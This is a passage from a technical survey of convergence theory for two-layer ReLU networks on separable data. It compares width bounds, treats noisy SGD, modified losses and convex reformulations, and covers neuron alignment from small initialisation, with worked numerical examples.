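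and the step size η is at most 1, then with probability at least 1 − 3δ the average loss over the first 32A²/(κ²ηε) steps is at most ε.

The proof compares the training path with a reference network, in which each neuron has moved from its starting weights by λa_s v(w_s)/√m, where λ now stands for 4A/κ. On separable data this moves positive neurons towards w* and negative neurons towards −w*, as in the separating-direction argument. The total distance from the starting weights to the reference is at most λ. If the reference has a loss of at most ε/4 when computed with the current activation pattern, each gradient step reduces the squared distance to the reference by at least η times the current loss, minus ηε/2. The squared distance cannot be negative, so the average loss over T steps is at most λ²/(ηT) + ε/2, which equals ε at the stated T.

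The remaining step is to show that few neurons switch. The theorem bounds each neuron's movement by 4λ/(κ√m), which is κ²/16 at the smallest allowed width.

Sufficiently wide networks therefore reach any positive logistic loss on every separable data set. Once the average loss is below ln 2/n, the network also classifies every point correctly, since a single misclassified point adds at least ln 2/n to the average. But for n = 1,000 points with γ = 0.1 (so κ = 0.05) and ε = δ = 0.01, the theorem requires about 2 × 10¹⁷ neurons and, at η = 1, about 160 million steps. Each neuron then moves by at most 0.00016, and about one in 8,000 can switch between active and inactive on a given point. The required width also grows with ln²(1/ε), so the theorem gives a separate width for each target loss and does not show that the loss of one fixed network converges to zero.

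### Less width, larger starting weights

Munteanu and colleagues cut the width for the logistic loss from order κ⁻⁸ ln n to order κ⁻² ln n, with no dependence on ε. The number of steps is of order ln²(1/ε)/(εκ²). Their neurons start in pairs with identical input weights and opposite output weights, so the initial output is exactly zero. The usual analysis needs the factor 1/√m to keep the initial output from being too large. Pairing makes that factor unnecessary, so the starting weights can be large enough, relative to how far they move, that no neuron switches.

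The remaining width κ⁻² ln n comes from sampling. A finite network samples m neurons from the Gaussian distribution, and m must be about this large for the sampled margin to be close to κ on all n points.

They also proved that fitting some data sets with kernel margin κ requires a network width of at least order 1/κ. These data sets cannot be linearly separable, because two ReLU neurons can fit any separable data set, so the lower bound does not rule out much narrower networks for separable data.

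Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization and Generalization of Gradient Descent for Shallow ReLU Networks*, treat separable data directly and cover a broad class of smooth losses. They also use paired neurons, but keep the factor 1/√m. For the logistic loss with step size η ≤ 3.2, the average loss over the first T steps is at most

(3η + 16 ln²T/γ²)/(ηT).

For γ = 0.1 and the largest step size, this falls below 0.01 after about 14 million steps. The required width is still of order 1/γ⁸ up to logarithms, the same as that of Ji and Telgarsky, although the paper's full title refers to minimal width. With the explicit constants included, the formula gives about 3 × 10²⁴ neurons in this example. The main improvement is in the test error bound, which falls from order 1/(γ²√n) to order 1/(γ²n), up to logarithms.

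On linearly separable data, a short calculation shows how far starting weights can replace width. Take p pairs of neurons with output weights 1 and −1, train the input weights by SGD on the hinge loss, and let all points have length at most 1. Suppose that at least one pair is active on every data point and that no neuron ever switches. Each non-zero update then raises the inner product of the weights' total movement with the reference vector W* by at least 2η. The Perceptron argument for leaky ReLU networks carries over and gives at most

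p‖w*‖²(1/η + p)

updates. An update moves a neuron by at most η, so no neuron ever moves further than p‖w*‖²(1 + ηp). If every |w·x| is larger than this at the start, no neuron switches, as the argument assumed.

With 17 pairs of neurons and η = 0.01, SGD makes at most 198,900 updates on n = 1,000 points of length 1 with ‖w*‖ = 10, and no neuron moves further than 1,989. Gaussian starting weights with a standard deviation of 3 × 10⁹ satisfy both conditions with probability above 98%. The 34 neurons then reach a hinge loss of exactly zero, as on orthogonal points.

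The drawback is that the network is only a linear model on 17 random half-spaces, with starting weights about a million times larger than any change training makes to them. Networks in practice do not train this way. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (Town, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) describes the kernel regime as unrepresentative because its features stay nearly unchanged, whereas training from small weights changes them substantially.

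### Nearly orthogonal inputs

In *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data*, Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach (2025) prove that a width of order ln n is enough for training to reach zero loss at any starting scale if the n inputs are nearly orthogonal. They train both layers by gradient flow on the square loss, and the targets can be any non-zero numbers. If the targets are labels of ±1, zero square loss means y·f(x) = 1 on every point, so the hinge loss is zero as well.

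For inputs of length 1 and labels ±1, their condition is that the matrix of inner products xᵢ·xₖ differs from the identity by less than 1/√n in operator norm. Such inputs are linearly independent, so every labelling of them is linearly separable. Random inputs meet the condition with high probability when the dimension d is at least a constant times n². The theorem also requires every neuron's output weight a_j and input weight vector w_j to satisfy |a_j| ≥ ‖w_j‖ at the start. Gradient flow preserves the difference a_j² − ‖w_j‖², so a_j then cannot change sign. They give an example in which training fails without this condition on the weights.

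With p ≥ 4 ln(n/ε) neurons, the loss converges to zero with probability at least 1 − ε. The proof bounds the ratio of the squared gradient norm to the loss from below along the training path. This bound resembles the PL* condition, but it only has to hold at the weights that training visits.

When the inputs are exactly orthogonal, different points' contributions to a neuron's gradient are also orthogonal, so they cannot cancel. The ratio is then at least 2/n times the minimum over data points xᵢ of the average over neurons of a_j² 1(w_j·xᵢ > 0). It is positive as long as each data point has at least one active neuron. Weak correlations between inputs reduce the ratio by a bounded amount.

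Each point must also keep at least one active neuron. Suppose yᵢ is positive and some neuron with a positive output weight is active on xᵢ. While the output on xᵢ is below yᵢ, the gradient pushes this neuron's input on xᵢ upwards. If the output is above yᵢ, it is positive, so some neuron with a positive output weight must be active on xᵢ. The last such neuron therefore cannot switch off in either case. Because the data points are nearly orthogonal, the other points affect this neuron's input on xᵢ too little to change this.

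At the start, a neuron has the right output sign and is active on xᵢ with probability ¼. All p neurons miss the point with probability (3/4)ᵖ, so the chance that at least one of the n points is missed is at most n(3/4)ᵖ. For 1,000 points and ε = 0.01, the theorem requires 47 neurons. Dana and colleagues also prove that avoiding missed points at the start requires a width of order ln n. On exactly orthogonal data, a missed point stays missed throughout training.

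The loss falls exponentially, at a rate of at least order 1/n. For exactly orthogonal inputs, the final rate lies between order 1/n and order 1/√n. Experiments with 1,000 to 2,000 points in 2,000 dimensions gave a rate close to 1/√n, and Dana and colleagues conjecture that this is typical.

The requirement that d be of order n² appears far too strict. In 100 dimensions, networks with a width of order ln n almost always fitted 2,900 random points but almost never fitted 3,100. The number of points at which training began to fail grew in proportion to d.

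Town and colleagues also obtain the ln n width for orthonormal inputs, in the limit where the starting weights go to zero. The squared weights of the solution sum to order √n, which is within a constant factor of the smallest possible value for a network that fits the data.

Orthonormal points allow a direct comparison of the bounds. With labels ±1, w* is the sum of the points times their labels, so its length is √n and the margin is 1/√n. The kernel matrix is half the identity, so λ = ½. Leaving out ε and the failure probability, the guarantees compare as follows:

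| Guarantee | Loss | Width for n orthonormal points | Data covered | Starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | square | n⁶ | no two inputs parallel | Gaussian |
| Ji and Telgarsky | logistic | n⁴ ln n | positive kernel margin | Gaussian |
| Lei and colleagues | logistic | n⁴ times logarithms | realizable near the start | Gaussian, in pairs |
| Munteanu and colleagues | logistic | n ln n | positive kernel margin | Gaussian, in pairs |
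| Dana and colleagues | square | ln n | nearly orthogonal | any scale, with \|a_j\| ≥ ‖w_j‖ |
| Brutzkus and colleagues | hinge | ln n | exactly orthogonal | any bounded symmetric distribution |

### Wrong labels and small starting weights

*Training shallow ReLU networks on noisy data using hinge loss* (George, Murray and colleagues, 2023) gives conditions under which a ReLU network loses exactly the points with wrong labels. The data are 2n points of length 1. Each point is the sum of a signal, √s·v or −√s·v depending on its true class, and a random noise vector of length √(1 − s) orthogonal to v. In high dimension, the noise vectors are nearly orthogonal to each other. In each class, k points have the wrong label. The correctly labelled points have a margin of at least √s.

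Full-batch gradient descent trains the input weights of 2m neurons, whose output weights are ±1. The initial weight vectors have norms much smaller than the step size η, which is itself small. With high probability, training stops within a constant times n/η steps, and the outcome depends on the signal strength s. In the table, c stands for constants that differ from row to row.

| Signal strength s | Width needed | Training loss | Test error |
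|---|---|---|---|
| below about 1/√(nd) | order ln n | zero | at least 1/8 |
| from about √(ln n/d) to 1/n | order ln n | zero | at most exp(−cds²) |
| from about 1/n to 1/k | any | zero on correct labels, 1 on each wrong label | at most exp(−cds²) |

The boundary near s = 1/n comes from a competition between a point's own updates and those of the other points. Suppose a point with signal −√s·v is wrongly labelled +1, and a positive neuron is active on it. The point's own update raises the neuron's input there by η. Each correctly labelled +1 point that activates the neuron lowers this input by about ηs, because the two signals point in opposite directions. With about n such points, the total decrease is about ηns, which outweighs the increase of η when s is well above 1/n. The neuron then switches off on the mislabelled point. In the third regime this happens to every neuron of the matching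 sign, leaving the mislabelled points dead.

When the dimension is larger than the number of points, as in the study by Karhadkar and colleagues, the data are almost surely separable even with the wrong labels. Zero loss is therefore possible, but gradient descent stops at an average loss of k/n, the fraction of wrong labels. The network predicts new points well because it does not fit the wrong labels.

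Adding neurons does not prevent the network from losing a data point. The theorem for the third regime requires n to be at least a constant times ln(m/δ), so it covers widths up to exponential in n. The kernel guarantees also apply to such data when they are separable, but they assume starting weights that are large compared with how far the neurons move. Here the first gradient step is longer than the starting weights, so it largely determines which points each neuron is active on. A later example shows that, with small starting weights, no width is enough for some separable data, even with correct labels.

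## Changed algorithms and losses that guarantee zero loss

In 2018 Wang and colleagues changed SGD so that it reaches zero hinge loss on every linearly separable data set, for an ordinary ReLU network of any width and any starting weights. The hidden layer gets no gradient from a dead data point, so their algorithm adds the missing update. Others have since changed the loss instead, or replaced gradient training with a convex program.

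### Noise in the activity test

When plain SGD draws a point (x, y) with positive loss, it moves a neuron only if the neuron is active on x. Wang and colleagues alter this test for some of the neurons. They fix the output weights, with at least one positive and one negative. For each neuron whose output weight has the same sign as y (a matching neuron, for short), they draw a Gaussian random number ε_j with mean zero and standard deviation τ. The neuron moves by the usual amount, ηv_j yx, if

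w_j·x + ε_j ≥ 0.

The test for the other neurons has no added noise. The noise affects only which neurons are updated. It is not added to the weights or the output, so the loss is unchanged, and a point with y·f(x) ≥ 1 still causes no update.

If x is a dead point and the noise is much larger than the inputs w_j·x, each matching neuron moves about half the time. Each move raises the neuron's input on x by η|v_j|‖x‖², so after enough moves the neuron is active on x.

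In the earlier three-point example, w = (−1.25, 0) and u = (−3.75, 0) form a bad minimum with loss 2/3. Suppose η = 0.5 and τ = 10. When SGD draws the +1 point (1, 0), the input w·x is −1.25, and the noise makes it positive with probability 0.45. If it does, w moves 0.5 to the right. Five such updates take w to (1.25, 0), where the outputs on the three points are 1.25, 1 and −3.75, and the loss is zero.

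If the noise is too small, updates are rare. With τ = 0.25 in the same example, each draw has a probability of about one in 3.5 million of producing the first update. Wang and colleagues recommend choosing τ to match the size of the inputs w_j·x. Their theorem counts only the draws that change the weights, so it holds for small τ too, even though the wait between updates can then be very long.

### Why the Perceptron proof still works

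The proof again tracks the inner product of the weights W with the reference vector W* from the leaky ReLU proof. Let k be the total number of neurons, v the vector of output weights, ‖v‖ its length, and v_min the smallest |v_j|. Data points have length at most 1, and the input weights start at zero.

Each neuron that moves increases W·W* by η|v_j|y(w*·x), which is at least ηv_min. Every non-zero update moves at least one neuron, so after t such updates W·W* is at least ηv_min t.

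**Growth.** An update changes ‖W‖² by

2η · y Σ v_j(w_j·x) + η²‖x‖² Σ v_j²,

where both sums run over the neurons that move. In plain SGD the first sum, multiplied by y, is y·f(x), which is below 1 whenever SGD updates. The noise can only lower it. An inactive matching neuron that moves adds a negative term or zero, and an active matching neuron that stays put removes a positive one. So ‖W‖² still grows by less than 2η + η²‖v‖² per update.

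For the other neurons these signs are reversed, so an inactive one that moved would add a positive term, possibly as large as its input on x, and the bound would fail. Wang and colleagues therefore add no noise to these neurons. They report that adding noise to every neuron works well in practice, but they could not prove that this converges.

The two bounds combine through the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, as before:

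ηv_min t ≤ W·W* ≤ √k‖w*‖ · √(t(2η + η²‖v‖²)),

and therefore

t ≤ k(η‖v‖² + 2)‖w*‖²/(ηv_min²).

If ‖v‖ = 1 and all output weights have the same size, then v_min² = 1/k and the bound becomes k²‖w*‖²(1 + 2/η), which equals the leaky ReLU bound at α = 1/k. For ‖w*‖ = 10 and η = 1, the bound is 30,000 updates with 10 neurons and 3,000,000 with 100. The paper's comparison formula has 1/η where the leaky ReLU derivation gives 2/η, which would make the leaky ReLU bound 20,000 at α = 1/10. Starting weights of length up to 1 per neuron raise the bound for 10 neurons only slightly, to about 31,300.

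The factor k² appears because the proof relies on only one neuron moving at each update. One neuron moving at full rate makes as much progress as k leaky neurons moving at slope 1/k. But with large noise, about half of the matching neurons move. If half of the output weights are positive and half negative, that is about a quarter of the network, and the same calculation gives roughly 16‖w*‖²(1 + 2/η) updates, or 4,800 in the example at any width. The theorem's worst case is therefore unlikely when τ is large.

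Using the same compression argument as for leaky ReLU networks, Wang and colleagues conclude that a ReLU network may need on the order of k²‖w*‖² training points to predict reliably, against ‖w*‖²/α² for a leaky one. They call this difference fundamental, at least in the worst case. But the compression argument depends on the number of updates SGD actually makes, and with large noise that number need not grow with k. Their lower bound on the number of updates does not grow with k either. On the orthogonal unit vectors, noisy SGD from zero weights needs at least ‖w*‖²/(η‖v‖²) updates, which is 100 in the example.

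Noise also complicates the decision to stop. A pass through the data without any update may mean that the loss is zero, or that every matching neuron happened to fail its test. Wang and colleagues show that after p quiet passes in a row, the loss is zero with probability at least

1 − Φ(w_max/τ)^(p·m),

where Φ is the Gaussian distribution function, w_max bounds the length of every neuron's input weights, and m is the number of positive or negative neurons, whichever is smaller. With five neurons of each sign and τ = 10w_max, three quiet passes leave a chance of about one in 10,000 that some point is still unsolved. If τ is only a third of w_max, the same formula guarantees almost nothing.

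The journal version, published in May 2019, adds a rule for training the output weights together with the hidden weights. An output weight changes only when its sign matches the label of the current point, so it can grow but never change sign. Wang and colleagues state that the convergence results still hold, with different constants.

### Plain and noisy SGD compared

Wang and colleagues ran both algorithms 100 times in each setting, with the same starting weights, step sizes and order of data. On the synthetic data, a run succeeded if the training loss fell to 10⁻¹⁰ or below.

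| Data | Dimension | Training points | Neurons | η | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian or uniform points, labelled by a random linear classifier | 128 | 20 to 200 | 2 to 20 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Iris flowers, one species against the other two | 4 | 30 to 150 | 2 to 10 | 0.1 | 10 |
| MNIST images of the digits 3 and 5 | 784 | 200 to 2,000 | 2 to 40 | 0.001 up to 4 neurons, then 0.01 | 10 |

Noisy SGD succeeded in every run in every setting. Plain SGD sometimes got stuck, mostly in narrow networks, and succeeded more often as the width grew. The paper shows its success rates as shaded grids without numbers, so we know that plain SGD can fail on ordinary data but not how often.

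The theorem guarantees that noisy SGD eventually succeeds. In the experiments, it did so within a practical number of passes, at most 5,000 on the synthetic data and 100 on the Iris data.

### A loss without dead points

In *Learning two-layer ReLU networks is nearly as easy as learning linear classifiers*, Yang, Sadeghi and colleagues (2021) modify the hinge loss so that gradient descent and SGD reach a global minimum on linearly separable data. They prove that this solution is also a global minimum of the original hinge loss, and they bound the number of iterations needed to reach it.

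One loss with these properties is easy to construct, though it need not be the one that Yang and colleagues use. For a point (x, y), treat each matching neuron as linear, and leave the other neurons as ReLUs. This replaces y·f(x) with

g(x, y) = Σ |v_j|(w_j·x) − Σ |v_j|σ(w_j·x),

where the first sum runs over the matching neurons and the second over the rest. The new loss is max(0, 1 − g). Three short steps show why minimising it also minimises the hinge loss:

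- A linear neuron's output w_j·x is never larger than σ(w_j·x), so g is never larger than y·f(x). The new loss is therefore at least the hinge loss.
- The new loss is zero when every positive neuron has a large enough multiple of w* as its input weights and every negative neuron the same multiple of −w*. So its minimum on separable data is zero, and the hinge loss is zero there too.
- The first sum is linear in the input weights and σ is convex, so 1 − g is convex, and so is the loss. It has no bad local minima.

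In the one-neuron example with a single point at x = 1 and label +1, the hinge loss is flat for w < 0. The new loss is max(0, 1 − w), the hinge loss of a linear classifier. From w = −0.2 with a step size of 0.1, gradient descent now reaches zero loss after 12 steps.

The Perceptron proof applies here as well. Every matching neuron moves at every update, which is what noisy SGD would do if the noise always let matching neurons through. With equal numbers of positive and negative neurons, ‖v‖ = 1 and zero starting weights, SGD makes at most

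4‖w*‖²(1 + 2/η)

updates. For ‖w*‖ = 10 and η = 1 this is 1,200 at any width, against 100 for the Perceptron. So randomness is not essential to escaping the bad minima. The matching neurons only need some push from a dead point.

### Enumerating the activation patterns

Both of these methods rely on separability. *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers* (Pilanci and Ergen, 2020) gives a convex form of the training problem for any data and any convex loss. The problem trains both layers and adds weight decay, a penalty (β/2)Σ(‖w_j‖² + v_j²) with fixed β > 0, to the training loss.

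The original problem is non-convex because the network multiplies output weights by input weights, and because the set of points on which a neuron is active (its activation pattern) changes as its weights change. The method removes both sources of non-convexity.

1. **List the patterns.** Each data point x divides the space of input weights into a half where w·x is positive and a half where it is negative. The n dividing hyperplanes cut the space into finitely many regions, one for each pattern. Let P be the number of patterns.
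2. **Solve a convex program.** Give each pattern i two vectors, aᵢ for neurons with positive output weight and bᵢ for neurons with negative output weight. Each vector stands for the product |v_j|w_j. Within a fixed pattern the ReLU is linear, so the output on a point x is the sum of (aᵢ − bᵢ)·x over the patterns that contain x. Linear inequalities keep aᵢ and bᵢ in the region of their pattern. The program minimises the loss plus βΣ(‖aᵢ‖ + ‖bᵢ‖).
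3. **Recover the network.** Each non-zero aᵢ becomes a neuron with input weights aᵢ/√‖aᵢ‖ and output weight √‖aᵢ‖. Each non-zero bᵢ becomes a neuron in the same way, with output weight −√‖bᵢ‖.

The penalty changes from squared norms to norms because, for a fixed product |v_j|w_j = a, the minimum of ½(‖w_j‖² + v_j²) is ‖a‖, attained when ‖w_j‖ = |v_j|. One vector per pattern and sign is enough because two neurons that share both can be merged into one without changing the output on the training data or raising the penalty.

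Pilanci and Ergen prove that the convex program and the original problem have the same minimum value if the network has at least as many neurons as the one recovered from the convex program. Some optimal solution needs at most n + 1 neurons.

For the single point x = 1 with label +1 and the hinge loss, the program minimises max(0, 1 − a) + βa over a ≥ 0. If β is below 1, the minimum is at a = 1, and the recovered neuron has input and output weights of 1 and zero hinge loss. Gradient flow on the original problem from w = −0.2 leaves the hinge loss at 1 even with weight decay, which shrinks both weights towards zero. On any separable data set, the program's optimum has exactly zero hinge loss if β is small enough. A larger β can leave the loss positive, as it does in this example when β is above 1.

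### What the convex form costs

The program has 2dP variables and 2nP inequalities. If the data points span r dimensions, the number of patterns is at most

P ≤ 2[C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, r−1)],

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items out of n. With 100 training points that span all d dimensions, the bound gives:

| d | Patterns | Variables | Inequalities |
|---|---|---|---|
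| 2 | 200 | 800 | 40,000 |
| 3 | 9,902 | 59,412 | 1,980,400 |
| 10 | 4 × 10¹² | 8 × 10¹³ | 8 × 10¹⁴ |

Pilanci and Ergen bound the solution time by a constant times d³r³(n/r)^(3r), which is polynomial in n for a fixed dimension and exponential in the dimension. They note that, even for two neurons, no method can avoid the exponential growth unless P = NP.

The training problem is therefore non-convex in the network's weights, but a convex problem in other variables has the same minimum value. Gradient descent works on the original weights, where the plateaus remain. Convexity also does not make the problem easy, because the convex program has exponential size. This is consistent with Manurangsi and Reichman (2018), who proved in *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* that minimising the squared error is NP-hard for a single ReLU, even approximately, and for two ReLUs even when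 a perfect fit exists.

Linearly separable data with the hinge loss are not among the hard cases. For such data, the convex program is useful for theory and as a benchmark for how close gradient descent comes to the best regularised network.

To make the program smaller, Pilanci and Ergen draw random vectors and keep only the patterns of those vectors. In a small test with 50 points in the plane, 50 neurons and the hinge loss, most of the ten SGD runs ended slightly above the true minimum, and even the sampled program could reach a lower loss than SGD. In another small test, with the squared loss and five points on a line that are not linearly separable, SGD got stuck when the network had 8 neurons, and more runs reached the minimum with 15 and 50.

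*Implicit Convex Regularizers of CNN Architectures* (2020) extends the convex programs to convolutional networks with two and three layers. Each neuron in these networks takes only a small patch of the image as input, so r is the patch size (9 for a 3 × 3 filter) instead of the size of the whole image. *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time* (2024) avoids the exponential running time by finding an approximate optimum, under assumptions about how the data are distributed.

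*Deep-ICE* (He, Miao and Little, 2026) instead searches directly for the two-layer ReLU network that misclassifies the fewest points. Its worst-case time grows like n^(dk + 1) for n points in d dimensions and k neurons. With 100 points and two neurons, this is 10¹⁰ in the plane and 10⁴² in ten dimensions. The exact method handles small data sets, and a heuristic that first shrinks the data extends it to larger ones.

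### Why not use a linear classifier?

The Perceptron is enough to classify separable data. Wang and colleagues concede this and use such data only as a test case for training.

The objection is strongest for the modified loss constructed above, because that loss can reach zero only on linearly separable data. Suppose the loss is zero. Let A be the sum of |v_j|w_j over the positive neurons and B the same sum over the negative ones. On a +1 point, A·x is at least 1 plus the negative neurons' ReLU outputs, and those are at least B·x, so (A − B)·x ≥ 1. On a −1 point the same steps give (A − B)·x ≤ −1, so A − B linearly separates the data. Fitting data that no hyperplane separates is the usual reason for having a hidden layer, and training with this loss gives up that ability.

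Noisy SGD does not inherently have this limitation, since it stops wherever the ordinary hinge loss is zero, including at networks that no linear classifier could replace. Its guarantee covers only separable data, though, while the convex program handles all data but requires too much computation to use in high dimensions.

These methods are more useful for diagnosing why plain SGD fails. Plain and noisy SGD use the same data, network, loss and starting weights, and differ only in whether a dead point can move a neuron. Plain SGD therefore fails because dead points produce no updates, not because the network has too few neurons or the data is too difficult. Great width is also unnecessary, since noisy SGD needs only two neurons, whereas the kernel guarantee of Ji and Telgarsky required about 10¹⁷ for an example with ‖w*‖ = 10.

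A ReLU network trained on separable data is also not always equivalent to a linear classifier. Wang and Pilanci (2021), in *The Convex Geometry of Backpropagation*, study data in which inner products are positive between points of the same class and zero or less between points of different classes. They train both layers by gradient flow on the logistic loss, from small weights with |v_j| = ‖w_j‖, and assume that each class has a suitable neuron at the start. Up to scaling, the network converges to the one that minimizes Σ(‖aᵢ‖ + ‖bᵢ‖) among all networks with y·f(x) ≥ 1 on every point. Earlier theorems guaranteed only convergence to a stationary point of this problem, which could be a saddle point or a local minimum.

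The three example points meet the condition. The best network for them has a = (1, ⅓) for the +1 class and b = (−1, 0) for the −1 class, with a total length of 2.054. The best linear classifier, written as two neurons with input weights (1, ⅓) and (−1, −⅓), has a total length of 2.108. The two disagree on some new points, such as (−0.25, 1), where the linear classifier outputs 0.08 and predicts +1, while the network outputs −0.17 and predicts −1.

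Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2024), in *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Effectively Linear Networks?*, prove that the only odd functions (f(−x) = −f(x)) a two-layer ReLU network without biases can represent are linear. If the data satisfy certain symmetry conditions, such a network learns in the same way as a linear network.

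## Training followed from small random weights to the end

*Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features* (Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly, 2018) describes what a ReLU network does before its loss begins to fall. If the starting weights are small enough, the neurons first turn towards a few directions that depend only on the data, and then they grow. In the kernel regime, by contrast, neurons barely turn. For some separable data sets, later papers follow training from small starting weights to zero loss in networks of modest width.

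### How neurons turn before they grow

Take gradient flow on both layers, with the loss summed over the data. As before, let qᵢ be the rate at which the loss on point i falls as yᵢf(xᵢ) grows. The input weights of neuron j then move with velocity

w_j′ = v_j Σᵢ qᵢ yᵢxᵢ,

where the sum runs over the points on which the neuron is active. While the network's output is near zero, qᵢ has the same value on every point (1 for the exponential loss, ½ for the logistic loss). For the exponential loss the sum is therefore

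D(w_j) = Σ yᵢxᵢ over the active points,

a label-weighted sum of the data. It depends on neuron j alone, so in this phase the neurons do not influence one another.

Suppose that |v_j| = ‖w_j‖ at the start, an equality that gradient flow preserves. Let u be the unit vector in the direction of w_j, and let s be the sign of v_j. Splitting the velocity into a turning part and a growing part gives

u′ = s(D − (D·u)u) and ‖w_j‖′ = s(D·u)‖w_j‖.

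How fast a neuron turns does not depend on its length. The length grows exponentially, so a neuron of starting length ε takes time proportional to ln(1/ε) to affect the output. Smaller starting weights therefore give neurons more time to turn.

For example, let the data be x₊ = (1, 0) with label +1 and x₋ = (−0.6, 0.8) with label −1. A positive neuron of length 10⁻⁶ that points almost straight down is active on x₊ only, so D = x₊ and the neuron turns towards (1, 0). Training adds only multiples of x₊ to its weights, so their vertical part never changes. When the neuron is within 1° of x₊, its length has grown by a factor of 57, to about 6 × 10⁻⁵. Its contribution to f(x₊) is then about 3 × 10⁻⁹, and the loss has hardly changed.

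Not every neuron ends up in a useful direction. The fate of a positive neuron depends on its starting angle, measured anticlockwise from x₊:

| Starting angle | Active at the start on | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| −90° to 90° | x₊, sometimes also x₋ | turns to 0°, the direction of x₊ |
| 90° to 127° | x₋ | turns away from x₋, becomes active on x₊, ends at 0° |
| 127° to 217° | x₋ | turns away from x₋ on the other side and dies at 217° |
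| 217° to 270° | nothing | dead from the start |

With random directions, about 60% of the positive neurons survive, and by symmetry so do about 60% of the negative ones.

Maennel and colleagues describe how neurons turn using the function G(w) = Σ yᵢσ(w·xᵢ), summed over all the data. On vectors of length 1, positive neurons move uphill on G and negative neurons move downhill, until they reach a strict local maximum or minimum, which the paper calls an extremal vector. G is linear on each region of weight space with a fixed activation pattern, and there are finitely many such regions, so the number of extremal vectors is also finite. In the limit of infinitely small starting weights, the trained network is one of a finite list of functions, and this list depends on the data but not on the width.

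In one experiment, a network of 200 neurons learned to fit five points on a line with the target values 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. It usually learned the plain zigzag through the points when training started from small weights, but it learned a more complicated curve when training started from larger ones.

The approximation D(w_j) holds only while the outputs are near zero, which lasts for a time of order ln(1/ε). Maennel and colleagues do not bound how long the neurons take to turn, so at a practical starting scale the neurons might begin to grow before they finish turning.

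### Orthogonally separable data

The clearest answer is for orthogonally separable data, in which any two points with the same label have a positive inner product and any two with different labels have a negative one. Some papers also allow inner products of zero. Equivalently, (yᵢxᵢ)·(yₖxₖ) > 0 for every pair, so each yᵢxᵢ is itself a vector that separates the data. The three points from the earlier examples, (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (−1, 0) with labels +1, +1 and −1, are orthogonally separable.

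On such data a positive neuron can change its activation pattern in only one direction. Suppose it is on the boundary of being active on point i, so that w·xᵢ = 0. Then yᵢ(w·xᵢ) changes at a rate proportional to

Σₖ (yᵢxᵢ)·(yₖxₖ),

summed over the active points k, and every term is positive. The neuron can therefore become active on +1 points and inactive on −1 points, but neither change can reverse. It ends up active on exactly the +1 points, or on nothing. Negative neurons do the same with the classes exchanged.

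Min, Mallada and Vidal (2024), in *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization*, turned this into a bound on time. Let μ be the smallest cosine between two of the vectors yᵢxᵢ. A neuron that is active on *a* points and has not finished turning changes its activation pattern within a time of order 1/(*a*√μ). There are at most n changes, and these times add up to a total of order ln(n)/√μ. The bound does not depend on the starting scale ε, so the turning ends before the growth begins if ε is small enough.

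At that moment the network's outputs are still tiny, but it classifies every point correctly as long as at least one positive and one negative neuron are still alive. This is because only positive neurons are active on a +1 point and only negative neurons on a −1 point. From then on the network acts as two separate linear networks, one for each class, and Min and colleagues prove that the logistic or exponential loss falls to zero at least as fast as order 1/t.

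The width hardly matters unless the data points are exactly orthogonal. A positive neuron that starts active on at least one +1 point stays active on it and later becomes active on all the other +1 points. A random neuron meets this condition with probability at least ½, so k positive and k negative neurons fail with probability at most 2 · 2^(−k), or 0.2% for k = 10, whatever the number n of data points. On exactly orthogonal points, a neuron cannot become active on points where it started inactive, so the required width grows with ln n.

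The theorem's weak point is its starting scale, which must be below order exp(−(n/√μ) ln n)/√h for h neurons. For 100 points with μ = 0.25, and without the hidden constants, the exponential alone is 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. A far larger scale was small enough in the paper's experiment, which trained 50 neurons on MNIST images of the digits 0 and 1, with initial weights of standard deviation 10⁻⁶. Raw images have no negative pixels, so no two have a negative inner product, but subtracting the mean image made the data close to orthogonally separable. The neurons aligned with the two classes after about 2,000 steps. After about 3,000, the weights began to grow and the loss fell.

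Phuong and Lampert (2021) worked out the limit of training in *The Inductive Bias of ReLU Networks on Orthogonally Separable Data*. Their analysis assumes early alignment, relying on the argument of Maennel and colleagues. At any width, the limiting network combines two maximum-margin classifiers, one fitted to the +1 points alone and one to the −1 points alone. In the three-point example, the positive neurons approach the direction (1, ⅓) and the negative neurons approach (−1, 0), which agrees with the result of Wang and Pilanci.

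A 2025 paper by Min and colleagues connects this limit to neural collapse, a pattern that researchers often observe in deep classifiers late in training. The feature vector of a point is the list of its hidden-layer outputs, and under neural collapse the feature vectors of a class all shrink to one common vector. For orthogonally separable data and small balanced starting weights, the paper proves a weaker version under gradient flow, with some further conditions on the data and the starting weights:

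- The feature vectors of a class converge to a single direction, though their lengths can differ.
- The directions of different classes are at right angles.
- The output weights align with the class directions, with a minus sign for the −1 class.

In the example, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) end with identical feature vectors. Another +1 point at (2, 0) would have a feature vector in the same direction but twice as long. Feature vectors from opposite classes are at right angles because early alignment leaves no living neuron active on both classes. Training then maximises the margin within each class, which makes all the positive neurons parallel and so collapses each class onto a line. Unlike several earlier results on neural collapse, the proof does not require weight decay or a very wide network.

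### Leaky ReLU networks on symmetric data

Brutzkus and colleagues' theorem already guarantees zero hinge loss for leaky ReLU networks with fixed output weights. *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* analyzes gradient flow on both layers with the logistic loss and identifies the limiting classifier. It assumes that the data are linearly separable and symmetric, meaning that for every point x with label y, the data also contain −x with label −y.

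Symmetry makes early alignment especially simple. Whatever the direction of a neuron, it is active on exactly one of x and −x. The two points contribute yx with slope 1 and yx with slope α, which add up to (1 + α)yx. Every neuron therefore has the same push, a multiple m of the vector Σ yᵢxᵢ, and near zero the equations are linear:

w_j′ = v_j m and v_j′ = w_j·m.

Let m̄ be the unit vector along m. The quantity w_j·m̄ + v_j grows exponentially, w_j·m̄ − v_j shrinks, and the part of w_j perpendicular to m̄ stays constant. So every neuron approaches a multiple of (m̄, 1), and the initial sign of w_j·m̄ + v_j determines whether it becomes a positive or a negative neuron.

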